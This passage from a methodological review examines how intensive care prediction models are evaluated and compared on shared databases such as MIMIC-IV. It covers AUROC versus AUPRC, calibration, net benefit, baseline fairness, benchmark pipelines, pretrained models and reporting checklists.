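The AUROC rises by the same amount either way. The AUPRC rises by 0.25 for the correction at the top and by 0.02 for the other. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, at any prevalence. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They prefer the AUROC for comparing methods with no particular use in mind, because they see no reason to value one correction above another in that case. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the mistakes that matter are low in the ranking, but the AUPRC emphasizes those at the top.

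They also show that the AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is common. In simulations with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the AUPRC helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking of the second group worse. On four real datasets, one of them from MIMIC, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when the prevalences differed more. Far fewer patients die in the Boston hospital's cardiac surgery recovery unit than in its medical ICU, so a team that selects models by AUPRC may choose one that ranks the surgical patients badly.

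The AUPRC can still be useful despite this objection. If a unit's nurses can visit only the five patients at highest risk, the top of the ranking matters most, and the extra weight that the AUPRC gives it is an advantage. That advantage comes from the limited number of nurses and would remain even if half of the patients were at risk. For such a unit, though, the precision among the top five patients is easier to interpret than an area that averages over every threshold.

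*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading when the outcome is rare, because it measures only how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it. It also argues that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, and that it combines the quality of the ranking, the prevalence of the outcome and an unstated judgment about how serious errors are.

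The dependence on prevalence makes the AUPRC unsuitable for comparing cohorts. The GRU of van de Water and colleagues predicted ICU death in three databases with these results:

| Database | Deaths | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 15.8% | 0.839 | 0.538 | 3.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | 7.3% | 0.876 | 0.428 | 5.9 |
| eICU | 5.5% | 0.860 | 0.356 | 6.5 |

The AUPRC is highest in Amsterdam, where the AUROC is lowest. Some papers therefore divide the AUPRC by the prevalence, which is the AUPRC of random guessing. *CODE-II* (2025), a dataset of electrocardiograms, describes an AUPRC of 0.60 at a prevalence of 5% as 12 times better than random. The ratio helps in reading a single result, but it doesn't make results comparable across datasets with different prevalences, because its maximum also depends on the prevalence. A perfect model reaches 20 at a prevalence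 of 5% and 2 at 50%.

### Test sets with half positives

Some researchers rebalance the test set until half of the patients have the outcome, usually by removing survivors or duplicating the records of patients who died. If they remove survivors at random, the AUROC changes only by chance, but the AUPRC and precision rise sharply.

Guo reports both versions for predicting death in MIMIC-IV, with the results of an LSTM from earlier work as the main comparison. The precision, recall and accuracy at 12% deaths are calculated here from the balanced results:

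| Metric | Half deaths | 12% deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, LSTM | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC, LSTM | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Recall, LSTM | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision, LSTM | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy, LSTM | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, Guo's model | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC, Guo's model | 0.93 | 0.54 |

With equal numbers of deaths and survivors, a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.83 mean that the model flags about 15.4% of survivors. If 120 of 1,000 patients die, the model flags 90 of those who die and about 135 of the 880 survivors, so its precision falls to 90/225, or 40%. Its accuracy of 83% is higher than on the balanced set but lower than the 88% achieved by predicting that everyone survives.

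The LSTM's AUROC differs by only 0.02 between the versions, as expected given the published spread of ± 0.02. The AUROC of Guo's model differs by 0.08, too much for rebalancing alone to explain, so something else must differ between the two evaluations. Copying deaths before dividing the data into folds would have this effect, but nothing in the results shows that this happened. Guo calls the balanced protocol "more stringent", but it is more lenient for precision and AUPRC.

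### Calibration and decisions

A model can rank patients well and still predict risks that are badly wrong. The 48-hour death forecasts of Li and colleagues averaged 0.23%, but 2.6% of the patients died. This error comes partly from how they define the forecast. An alarm set to go off at a predicted risk of 10% would rarely do so.

The error can also go the other way. The deterioration model with an AUROC of 0.786 flags patients who score 0.47 or more. If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least 47% of the flagged patients would deteriorate, but 25% do.

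Researchers check calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and plotting each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. Rebalancing the training data often damages calibration, because a model trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors overestimates the risk of death. Recalibrating on a sample with the true prevalence usually corrects much of this, and it leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as it preserves the order of the scores.

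A threshold needs a medical justification. Van Calster and colleagues explain that raising an alarm at a risk of 10% implies accepting up to nine false positives for each true one. Many studies, including *SepsisLens* and the deterioration study, instead choose the threshold that maximizes F1, a combined score of precision and recall. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues examined, F1 was the only one that failed both of their main requirements. It doesn't reward correct probabilities, and it doesn't properly account for the harms of the two kinds of error.

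Net benefit does account for those costs. For a threshold $p$, applied to $N$ predictions,

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Applied to the deterioration model, the formula shows how much depends on the staff. Among 10,000 predictions there are 280 events, and at its F1 threshold the model catches about 74 of them with 222 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 predictions, where silence always scores 0:

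| False alarms accepted per event caught | Threshold $p$ | Model | Alarm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 70 | 82 |
| 9 | 10% | 50 | −800 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −2,960 |
| 2 | 33% | −37 | −4,580 |

If staff accept nine false alarms per event, the model gives the same net benefit as catching 50 events with no false alarms. If they accept only two, they would be better off without it. If checking a patient is almost no burden, checking everyone beats the model. The table keeps the model's alarm level fixed, and the model could do better with a level chosen for each row. A decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, makes that adjustment if the model is well calibrated.

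*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulated a sepsis warning system with data from the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can make the whole system less effective when staff have limited capacity to respond. The AUROC rises with improvements anywhere in the ranking, including among patients whom staff would not have time to see.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, shown on a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Few intensive care studies do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview that includes 33 systematic reviews of prognostic and early-warning models, found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.99 but very little information on calibration or the consequences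 of decisions.

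## Comparing a deep model with baselines and published results

A researcher can rank two models only after running both on the same cohort, with the same label, permitted inputs and split between training and test patients. Otherwise the gap between their AUROCs also reflects differences in setup, which often account for most of it. On HiRID, changing the minimum stay by six hours moved the scores more than changing the model did.

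Gradient boosting and a recurrent network need the record prepared differently, but both versions should start from the same information, cut off at the same prediction time. If only the network receives drug data, its lead partly reflects the value of that data.

Few teams follow this rule completely, because rebuilding other people's models is slow. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, had AI coding agents rebuild twelve models from the past decade. One agent worked on each model, and all followed the same template, tests and human review. Each rebuilt model had to learn to predict outcomes in artificial data where a single event code determined them, and the team repeated the test with shuffled outcomes as a control. The team did not consult the original developers, so a low score may reflect a flaw in the rebuilt version.

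### Tables of copied scores

The common shortcut is to train one new model and copy the other scores from earlier papers. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) did this in *PULSE-ICU* for a transformer they had pretrained on MIMIC-IV. They concede that "direct comparison is infeasible" but conclude that their model performed favorably against earlier ones.

For death in the ICU, they set their results beside those of van de Water and colleagues, whose benchmark is called Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB). On eICU, their AUROC was 0.864 and the best copied score 0.860. On HiRID, it was 0.927 against 0.849. Jang and colleagues credit the large lead on HiRID to their model's handling of long, dense records, which is plausible, since a HiRID stay averages 3,471 recorded events and an eICU stay 215. But several other things differ too:

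| | YAIB models | PULSE-ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the cohort | at least 30 hours | 31,517 stays, over nine-tenths of HiRID |
| Time resolution | hourly | every recorded event |
| Variables | 52 | 38 |
| Starting point | random weights | weights pretrained on MIMIC-IV |
| Repetition | five-fold cross-validation, five times | three random seeds |

A cohort that includes nine-tenths of the database probably contains many stays that a 30-hour minimum removes. That could explain much of the lead, since lowering the minimum to 24 hours raised the YAIB models' scores by more than 0.03. In a fairer test, Jang and colleagues also trained their own network on HiRID from random weights, and the pretrained version beat it with only 30% of the labeled data. This is good evidence for pretraining, but it doesn't show that the network beats gradient boosting.

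Copying baseline scores can also put a new model at a disadvantage. To predict death in hospital, Jang and colleagues trained their model on 24 hours of data and tested it on 48 without retraining, while the models whose scores they copied had trained on 48 hours. Their model's AUROC was 0.880. They call this comparable to or better than strong baselines, naming three networks, but the copied score for XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, was higher, at 0.886.

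Guo was more careful and extracted MIMIC-IV 2.0 with the same open-source code and 72-hour window as the study that supplied most of the copied scores. In this setting, Guo's transformer had an AUROC of 0.89, level with a language model called Meditron and ahead of gradient boosting at 0.85. The main experiments used version 3.1 and records of any length, and the AUROC rose to 0.98. With only four hours of data it was 0.93, higher than the 0.89 from 72 hours in the matched setting. More data per patient can't explain that, so the patients, the inputs or the test procedure must have made the task easier.

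Guo also trained baselines on version 3.1. The LSTM scored 0.75, which is 0.11 below its copied score, although the task had become easier for Guo's own model. A plain network without memory reached 0.88. When a recurrent network scores 0.13 below a plain one on time series, the most likely reason is poor training, so outperforming it is only weak evidence for the new architecture.

### Shared pipelines

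Shared pipelines are meant to make copying unnecessary by letting every team run the same preparation code. The earliest ones for MIMIC-III each fixed a complete experiment. Harutyunyan and colleagues published code for four tasks with a fixed list of test patients. According to a comparison of earlier benchmarks by van de Water and colleagues, the reference models in that benchmark are logistic regression and the LSTM, without gradient boosting. A team that adopts only these baselines therefore never compares its model with gradient boosting, the strongest simple competitor. Purushotham and colleagues did include gradient boosting, but they used a different cohort, so the two benchmarks' AUROCs for death in hospital can't be compared.

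MIMIC-Extract, which Shirly Wang and colleagues released in 2020, standardizes an earlier step, turning the raw MIMIC-III tables into clean hourly series. It includes example tasks, such as predicting death, length of stay and the start of treatments like ventilation. Researchers can also use the series for other tasks, so two papers that use MIMIC-Extract may differ in cohort and label.

Researchers don't always use the same benchmark in the same way. Pollet and McDermott cite a 2020 study by Bellamy, Celi and Beam, who found that only a small fraction of the papers citing these benchmarks had setups similar enough to compare directly.

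YAIB covers five databases, including MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. It relies on ricu, an R package that defines each clinical concept once, with its unit and plausible range, and records where to find it in each database. The researcher describes the cohort, the task, the preprocessing and the model in separate files, and can replace any of them without changing the others. Because YAIB covers many hospitals, its standard list of inputs is shorter and consists mostly of vital signs and laboratory values. Van de Water and colleagues say that drugs and chronic diseases still need harmonizing.

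MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, standardizes much less. It stores a patient's record as a list of events, each with a time, a code and sometimes a numerical value. A model written for this format can run on any hospital's data once someone has converted them. Two tools build on MEDS. ACES defines a task by its trigger, prediction time, horizon and exclusion rules. For example, a task might be to predict, 24 hours after a patient enters the ICU, whether they will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours, excluding patients who already have it. MEDS-DEV gives models a common interface, so a hospital can run someone else's model on its own records and report the score without sharing the data.

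MEDS doesn't translate codes, so two hospitals can store heart rate under different codes in valid MEDS files. Pollet and McDermott had to write a separate mapping for each database whenever a model needed particular variables.

| Pipeline | What it fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | MIMIC-III cohort, four tasks, test patients | strong simple baselines, newer data |
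| Purushotham and colleagues | MIMIC-III cohort, tasks, a wider set of baselines | agreement with other benchmarks |
| MIMIC-Extract | cleaning and hourly series for MIMIC-III | final cohort, task and model |
| YAIB | concepts, default cohorts and tasks, training and testing | changes by users, drug inputs |
| MEDS with ACES and MEDS-DEV | file format, form of task definitions, way of running models | meaning of codes, choice of tasks, tuning effort |

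### Fixed and flexible benchmarks

A fixed benchmark can keep a poor task in use for years. For example, Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality task selects patients by whether they later return to the ICU. Keeping this flawed rule is easier than correcting it, because a team that corrects it can no longer compare its result with earlier scores on the benchmark, and reviewers will ask for that comparison.

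Van de Water and colleagues made YAIB flexible because they think every task definition involves arbitrary decisions, no single definition suits everyone, and researchers will adapt tasks in any case. They acknowledge that "changes, however minor, can render results incomparable," and ask users to publish their code and a detailed list of changes. Without this information, results can become hard to compare. For example, Jang and colleagues describe their HiRID and eICU data as aligned with YAIB, but although the variables match, the minimum stay apparently does not. A team can avoid the problem by running all its models on both the unchanged default task and its own version.

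Many people in the field believe that progress depends on clinically meaningful tasks, which take experts a lot of time to define. To test how much a poor task harms a ranking of models, Pollet and McDermott compared ten of these clinical tasks with ten random ones on each of two databases, MIMIC-IV and the smaller NWICU from Northwestern University. In a random task, the model predicts whether a randomly chosen code will appear in the record within a randomly chosen time, such as whether a patient will receive intravenous acetaminophen within two days. The clinical tasks included kidney injury, low platelets, readmission and death after discharge.

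Pollet and McDermott averaged each model's AUROC over the ten tasks and checked how many of the 66 pairs of models kept the same order under different settings. On MIMIC-IV, the random and clinical tasks agreed on 91% of pairs. Across all combinations of database and task type, agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They conclude that random tasks are good enough for a first ranking of algorithms, and that researchers can save expert effort for studying where the ranking changes.

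The agreement is less impressive for the comparisons most papers make. The twelve models' averages on the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks ranged from 0.605 to 0.860, so many pairs were easy to order. The same models always ranked at the top and bottom, and the order changed mostly in the middle. A reported gain of 0.01 over a close rival involves the kind of pair whose order is least stable.

On MIMIC-IV, 15.2% of comparisons on individual clinical tasks went against the average ranking, compared with 8.3% on random tasks. Some of these exceptions seem to come from what each model was trained to predict. MOTOR, a pretrained network, learns to predict how long until each kind of event occurs, while MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict only the next event. Pollet and McDermott therefore expected MOTOR to do relatively better on tasks with a longer horizon. On NWICU it did, with a rank correlation of 0.80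 between the horizon and MOTOR's advantage. On MIMIC-IV, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

These results don't justify using tasks with leakage. The random tasks were medically arbitrary, but each one required predicting events after a stated time, and models were tested on patients held out from training. Leakage can change how models rank, as patient overlap did in the chest X-ray benchmark.

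### Gradient boosting and recurrent networks

Van de Water and colleagues ran six models on MIMIC-IV under identical conditions:

| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Kidney injury, AUROC | Kidney injury, AUPRC | Sepsis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.861 | 0.397 | 0.771 | 0.377 | 0.771 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.877 | 0.442 | 0.838 | 0.533 | 0.775 |
| GRU | 0.876 | 0.428 | 0.907 | 0.696 | 0.836 |
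| LSTM | 0.867 | 0.410 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.820 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.871 | 0.414 | 0.898 | 0.668 | 0.827 |
| Transformer | 0.869 | 0.422 | 0.896 | 0.656 | 0.800 |

For predicting death, gradient boosting and the GRU score the same, and logistic regression is 0.016 behind. Each model makes a single prediction from the first 24 hours, and a few summaries of that day apparently contain most of the useful information in the hourly series. For kidney injury, the GRU leads gradient boosting by 0.069, and the weakest network leads it by 0.058. The kidney models make a new prediction every hour, which favors models that can follow recent changes.

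Two other tasks, which predict a number instead of an event, fit this pattern only partly. Gradient boosting was best at predicting kidney function on the second day, with an average error of 0.24 mg/dL against 0.30 for the GRU. The transformer was best at hourly predictions of the remaining length of stay, but its average error of 39.0 hours was only about an hour smaller than gradient boosting's.

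Part of the GRU's lead on kidney injury may come from how the benchmark prepares data for gradient boosting. The trees receive only summaries of each variable's history, such as its mean. On a patient's fifth day, six hours of low urine output barely change an average over the whole stay. Separate summaries for the last six or 24 hours would give the trees this information, but van de Water and colleagues did not test them. When they removed the summaries altogether, the performance of gradient boosting fell by between 5.2% and 13.1%, and that of logistic regression by between 4.0% and 19.1%. A network can therefore show a large lead simply because the baseline receives only the latest values.

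Pollet and McDermott's results show how much feature preparation matters for one algorithm, XGBoost, which they used in three of their twelve models. ICU-XGBoost, the version from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 reproduction study, uses a small set of variables that clinicians consider important. MEDS-Tab-large automatically summarizes every code in the database in several ways and over several look-back periods, producing 5,983,579 features for MIMIC-IV. MEDS-Tab-tiny is a much smaller configuration of the same software.

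| Model | Ten clinical tasks, MIMIC-IV | Ten random tasks, MIMIC-IV | Neural networks it beats on the clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-tiny | 0.763 | 0.888 | 3 of 8 |
| ICU-XGBoost | 0.805 | 0.904 | 4 of 8 |
| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.860 | 0.951 | 8 of 8 |

A paper would call all three versions "XGBoost". Most of the networks beat the tiny version and none beat the large one, so whether a paper reports that networks beat gradient boosting depends on which version it uses as a baseline. The 0.097 difference between the tiny and large versions is bigger than most published improvements. On each of the 20 clinical tasks in the two databases, some version of XGBoost had the highest AUROC. The networks did better on the random tasks, where MOTOR tied with MEDS-Tab-large on MIMIC-IV.

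The millions of features help only with a suitable algorithm. Logistic regression on the same features as MEDS-Tab-large averaged just 0.689 on the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks.

Newer models were not reliably better. RETAIN, a recurrent network from 2016, averaged 0.80 over all 40 tasks, while TECO, a transformer from 2025, averaged 0.74. Pollet and McDermott conclude that the field has made progress, but that part of it came from better ways of presenting records to an algorithm that was available throughout the decade.

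One reason for caution about the winner, MEDS-Tab, is that McDermott helped develop both it and the second-place model, MEDS-EIC-AR, although giving each model its own agent and the same procedure reduces the risk of favoritism. The team also trained each model only once, so it didn't measure how much the scores vary between random seeds. MEDS-Tab-large is also slow. It took 28 hours per random task on MIMIC-IV, compared with two hours for MEDS-EIC-AR and about 11 seconds for ICU-XGBoost, though the team didn't adjust these times for differences in hardware.

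The two benchmarks give opposite results for kidney injury. MEDS-Tab-large reached 0.858 on MIMIC-IV, against 0.836 for the best network, whereas the best network beat the trees in YAIB. Pollet and McDermott's models make one prediction, 24 hours after entry to the ICU, whereas those in YAIB predict every hour. The trees also receive far more features. Either difference could explain the opposite results, and running MEDS-Tab-large on YAIB's hourly task would help to separate their effects.

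A fair baseline also needs tuning. Van de Water and colleagues gave the simple models 50 rounds of an automatic search for good settings and the networks 30, so the simple models had at least an equal chance. If a team spends months on its own network but runs the baseline with default settings, the difference in scores partly reflects that extra effort. Readers can check how many settings were tried for each model and compare the baseline's score with others' scores on the same task, as with Guo's LSTM.

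### Pretrained models of patient records

Researchers use a model pretrained on patient records in one of two ways. In linear probing, they leave the pretrained network unchanged and train a logistic regression on the summary it produces for each patient. In fine-tuning, they continue training the whole network on the labeled cases.

Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, compared six foundation models with models trained for a single task. Their benchmark, FoMoH, has 14 tasks, from readmission to stroke, and uses MIMIC-IV and the records of more than six million patients at Columbia University's hospital. They pretrained each foundation model separately on each database, then probed it with 100,000 labeled cases. They ranked the models by AUROC on each task and averaged the ranks. On MIMIC-IV,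 MOTOR had an average rank of 1.33, CEHR-GPT (a model that predicts the next event, as a language model predicts the next word) 2.00, and the best task-specific baseline 4.33. At Columbia, their average ranks were 1.79, 3.43 and 3.57, respectively.

An average rank doesn't show how large the differences are. Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, used FoMoH's task definitions and published the AUROCs. Their own model, ORA, learns to predict when each kind of event will next occur and what value it will have. On MIMIC-IV, they compared it with MOTOR and XGBoost:

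| Task | XGBoost | MOTOR | ORA (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.882 | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.748 | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.726 | 0.743 | 0.745 |
| Heart attack | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| Stroke | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.711 |

The pretrained models are much better at predicting death and long stays, with gains of 0.07 to 0.09. For the other four tasks the gains are at most 0.02, and for stroke they are negligible compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.02.

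Jing and colleagues also tested what the network should learn during pretraining, keeping the transformer and the encoding of the records the same. Learning to predict only the next event code gave a score of 0.926 for death in hospital. Learning when each event would occur raised this to 0.963, and adding the values raised it only slightly more, to 0.965. With Mamba, another type of network, the full method did worse on stroke than predicting only the next code, scoring 0.660 compared with 0.719.

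Pollet and McDermott's results cast doubt on MOTOR's lead over XGBoost. Both they and Jing and colleagues tested prediction of readmission within 30 days on MIMIC-IV. In Jing and colleagues' test, MOTOR beat XGBoost by 0.743 to 0.726. In Pollet and McDermott's, MOTOR scored 0.755 with linear probing and 0.760 with fine-tuning, well above ICU-XGBoost at 0.655 but below MEDS-Tab-large at 0.785. The order was the same for discharge within seven days, which is similar to the long-stay task, with ICU-XGBoost at 0.728, fine-tuned MOTOR at 0.808 and MEDS-Tab-large at 0.819. The two teams' cohorts may differ, so the scores are comparable only within each team. But within Pollet and McDermott's experiment, whether pretraining beat gradient boosting depended on the trees' features. Jing and colleagues prepared XGBoost's features using the method of MOTOR's developers, and nobody seems to have tested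 MEDS-Tab-large's features on their tasks.

To predict laboratory values four hours ahead in sepsis patients, Jing and colleagues included an even simpler baseline that repeats the patient's last measured value. On MIMIC-IV, this rule explained 88% of the variation in creatinine results, compared with 60% for ORA, and 91% of the variation in platelet results, compared with 61%. No pretrained model beat it on either test. For blood oxygen and glucose, which change quickly, the rule did worse than always predicting the average. At Columbia, one pretrained model narrowly beat the rule for creatinine and clearly beat it for platelets. Comparing pretrained models only with each other would not have shown how little some of them add for slowly changing values.

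The evidence for pretraining is stronger when few patients are labeled. In FoMoH, the best pretrained model's lead over the best baseline was usually largest with 100 labeled cases, and it often shrank as the number rose to 100,000. But pretraining added little for diseases that affect fewer than 1% of patients, such as stroke and one form of leukemia. Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that the networks learn too little about rare events during pretraining. Fine-tuning didn't reliably help, and for stroke and fatty liver disease on MIMIC-IV it made the results worse.

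The same pattern appears in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, whose experiments used YAIB. A transformer pretrained on two databases and fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV reached an AUPRC of 0.290 for predicting death with 1,000 labeled stays, against 0.261 for the same network without pretraining. With 9,000 stays, the two scored 0.388 and 0.384, respectively. The other comparison model was also a transformer, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradient boosting would have done better with 1,000 stays.

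The gain from pretraining looked much larger when MIMIC-III was the test database, but the pretraining data included MIMIC-IV, which overlaps with MIMIC-III. The cleanest of the three experiments used eICU, which has no such overlap, as the test database. There, pretraining raised the AUPRC from 0.209 to 0.284 with 1,000 stays and from 0.316 to 0.352 with 9,000.

A hospital with few labeled patients often has too few records for pretraining as well, so it would have to use a network pretrained elsewhere. Jeanselme and colleagues tried this with a Mamba network pretrained at Stanford, which they probed on Columbia's patients. It did consistently worse than the same network pretrained at Columbia, and also worse than the task-specific baseline. The two hospitals record care very differently, with an average of 118.4 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford. This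 comparison covered only one network and one pair of hospitals, and the Stanford network was not fine-tuned, although fine-tuning had helped Jang and colleagues' model on HiRID.

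## What a study must report

Readers cannot detect a fault in the cohort, inputs or split from the AUROC alone, and few have time to rebuild the model, so they depend on what the paper reports about how these were chosen. Three standards cover such papers. TRIPOD+AI lists what a prediction study should report, PROBAST+AI is a set of questions for judging how far a study's design may have biased its results, and REFORMS is a reporting checklist for any science that uses machine learning as evidence.

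### What the standards cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 checklist written mainly for regression models. Collins, Moons and colleagues chose its 27 items using two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 participants, and a consensus meeting. They stress that the list covers only reporting. It doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model, and it isn't a tool for judging quality. A study that splits its data by ICU stay can therefore meet the item on splits by reporting that it did so.

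Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge quality. They answer 34 questions, 16 about how the researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) rated a domain at high risk of bias if any answer was "no" or "probably no", and rated a model at low risk overall only if all four domains were at low risk.

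REFORMS comes from 19 researchers in several disciplines. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, set out 32 items in eight modules, one of them devoted to leakage. Its three items ask authors to justify that:

- the preparation of the data and the modelling used information from the training data only
- related or duplicate records, such as several from one patient, don't sit on both sides of the split
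- each input is legitimate for the task

Kapoor and colleagues give three examples of leakage. In 21 papers on preterm birth, researchers copied records of the rarer outcome before splitting the data into training and test sets. Other studies reported inflated results because images from the same patient were in both sets. A well-known model for predicting high blood pressure used drugs for high blood pressure as inputs.

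| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | eligibility rules, and a flow of participants with and without the outcome | origin of the data and how representative they are | excluded records with reasons, and the number of people as well as rows |
| Outcome | definition, time horizon, how and when assessed | definition, measurement and timing | definition and frequency |
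| Timing of inputs | how and when staff measured each input | whether each input is available when the model would run | why each input is legitimate |
| Split | division of the data, with participants and events in each part | validation strategy and risk of leakage | the leakage items above |
| Performance | ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness, with confidence intervals | sample size, missing data and overfitting | metrics, uncertainty and how the authors calculated it, fair baselines |

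The PROBAST+AI column follows *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that applied it.

### What they leave out for shared databases

The TRIPOD+AI item on inputs requires a paper to report when staff measured a value. If staff took a blood sample at 01:00 and the result was reported at 06:10, a paper can correctly report 01:00 and still use the result in a prediction made at 04:30, before anyone had it. PROBAST+AI comes closer to catching this problem because reviewers must judge whether each input would have been available, but they can't do that unless the paper says which of the database's timestamps the researchers used.

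TRIPOD+AI calls for the dates of the data but not the database version, and the dates don't identify a release of MIMIC-IV. REFORMS does better because it calls for a link that identifies the exact dataset and for the exact version of the code. TRIPOD+AI calls only for details of the code's availability, so a study can meet that requirement by stating that its code is not available.

A database's quirks can also make a well-reported choice ambiguous. Ramadan and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their experiment on diagnosis codes, and report that they split the admissions by date and removed patients with training admissions from the other sets. But a split by MIMIC's shifted dates is random in time, and only the three-year groups would make it roughly chronological. The ambiguity probably makes little difference to their conclusion, but it would matter in a study that claimed to test a model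 on later patients.

Both checklists also fit some ICU papers badly. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research whose main aim is a new machine learning method, which rules out many papers that introduce a network and test it on MIMIC, though they say parts of the list may still be useful for such work. Collins and colleagues didn't consider foundation models or language models when they wrote TRIPOD+AI, so it has no item on whether a network was pretrained on the test patients' records.

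A study on a shared ICU database should therefore state several things beyond the checklists:

- the exact version of the database and of any shared pipeline
- the code that turns the raw tables into the cohort, as well as the code for the model
- whether a row is a patient, a hospital admission or an ICU stay, and which of these the researchers split by
- the timestamp that decides whether the model may read a value
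- the rule that dates the outcome, if it has an onset
- the data behind any pretrained component, and its overlap with the test patients

### A statement of variable availability

Ramadan and colleagues propose a statement of variable availability that gives the source and assumed timing of each class of input and explains how those assumptions fit the intended clinical use. They advise researchers to prepare it with clinicians and database staff, and suggest plotting a few patients' timelines by stored time to show which data would have been available to the model at each hour.

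Here is a specimen for an invented study that predicts death in hospital on MIMIC-IV:

> The model runs once, 24 hours after a patient enters the ICU, and ranks every adult still there so that the senior doctor can decide whom to see first. It uses only values with a stored time before that hour. Age and sex come from the admission record, and vital signs and urine output come from the ICU charting system. Laboratory results come from the hospital laboratory system and include those from before the ICU stay. Diagnoses come only from the billing codes of earlier admissions, on the assumption that nobody has edited them since. Missing-value markers use the same stored times, so a test still in the laboratory counts as missing. The model doesn't use billing or procedure codes from the current admission, the discharge summary or the length of stay. Some stored times are those of later corrections,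 not first entries, so the model may lack a few values that staff already had.

A study must report when its model makes each prediction, because that determines which data the model may use. A model that runs at discharge to predict death within a year can use procedures charted late in the stay, but using them would be leakage in a model that runs before they are charted. A study using MIMIC-III must also state the delay it assumes before laboratory results become available.

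### A report card for one task

The ICU mortality task on MIMIC-IV in Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB) is a good test of how much a careful paper leaves unspecified, because van de Water and colleagues published their code and a long appendix.

| Item | What the paper reports | Unstated or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Database | MIMIC-IV | version 2.0 in one table, 2.2 in another |
| Intended use | comparison of models | no user or decision for the score |
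| Unit and age | ICU stays of adults aged 18 or over | number of patients in this cohort |
| Data quality rules | no stays under 6 hours, with invalid times, with measurements in fewer than four separate hours, or with 12 hours in a row without any | the last two rules look at the whole stay, including the time after the prediction |
| Minimum stay | 30 hours | |
| Final cohort | 52,045 stays, 3,779 deaths (7.3%) | |
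| Label | hospital death flag, with an ICU as the last ward | |
| Timing | window of hours 0 to 24, prediction at hour 24, gap of six hours | |
| Inputs | 52: age, sex, height, weight, 7 vital signs, 39 laboratory values, inspired oxygen, urine output; also markers for missing values | charted or stored time |
| Missing values | last known value, otherwise the training average | share missing for each input |
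| Split | five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | whether one patient's stays share a fold |
| Rare outcome | extra weight on deaths when training the networks | no recalibration afterwards |
| Baselines | logistic regression 0.861, gradient boosting 0.877, four networks 0.867 to 0.876 | no hospital severity score, such as APACHE |
| Uncertainty | standard deviation over the five repetitions | no interval over patients |
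| Other performance | AUPRC, and the GRU's AUROC on three other databases | no calibration results, clinical usefulness or subgroups |
| Code | cohort, preparation, training and trained models are public | |

Van de Water and colleagues count 75,652 stays in MIMIC-IV after their general exclusions. Version 2.2 has only 73,181 stays in total, so their results almost certainly come from version 2.0. Anyone who rebuilt the cohort from version 2.2 would find fewer stays and might look for a mistake in the code.

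The 75,652 stays belong to 53,090 patients, so about 30% are repeat stays. A sample configuration file in the appendix identifies rows by stay number alone, and the paper explicitly assumes that stays are independent. Both suggest that the data were split by stay, which would put some patients in both the training and test sets. The effect on mortality prediction is probably small.

The paper omits the confidence interval, but it can be estimated from the published counts. With 3,779 deaths and an AUROC of 0.877, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.004, roughly twice the published spread of 0.002. The 95% interval for gradient boosting is therefore about 0.87 to 0.88. There also appears to be a copying error in the table on the effect of age, sex, height and weight, which lists gradient boosting's AUROC on this task as 0.847 instead of 0.877.

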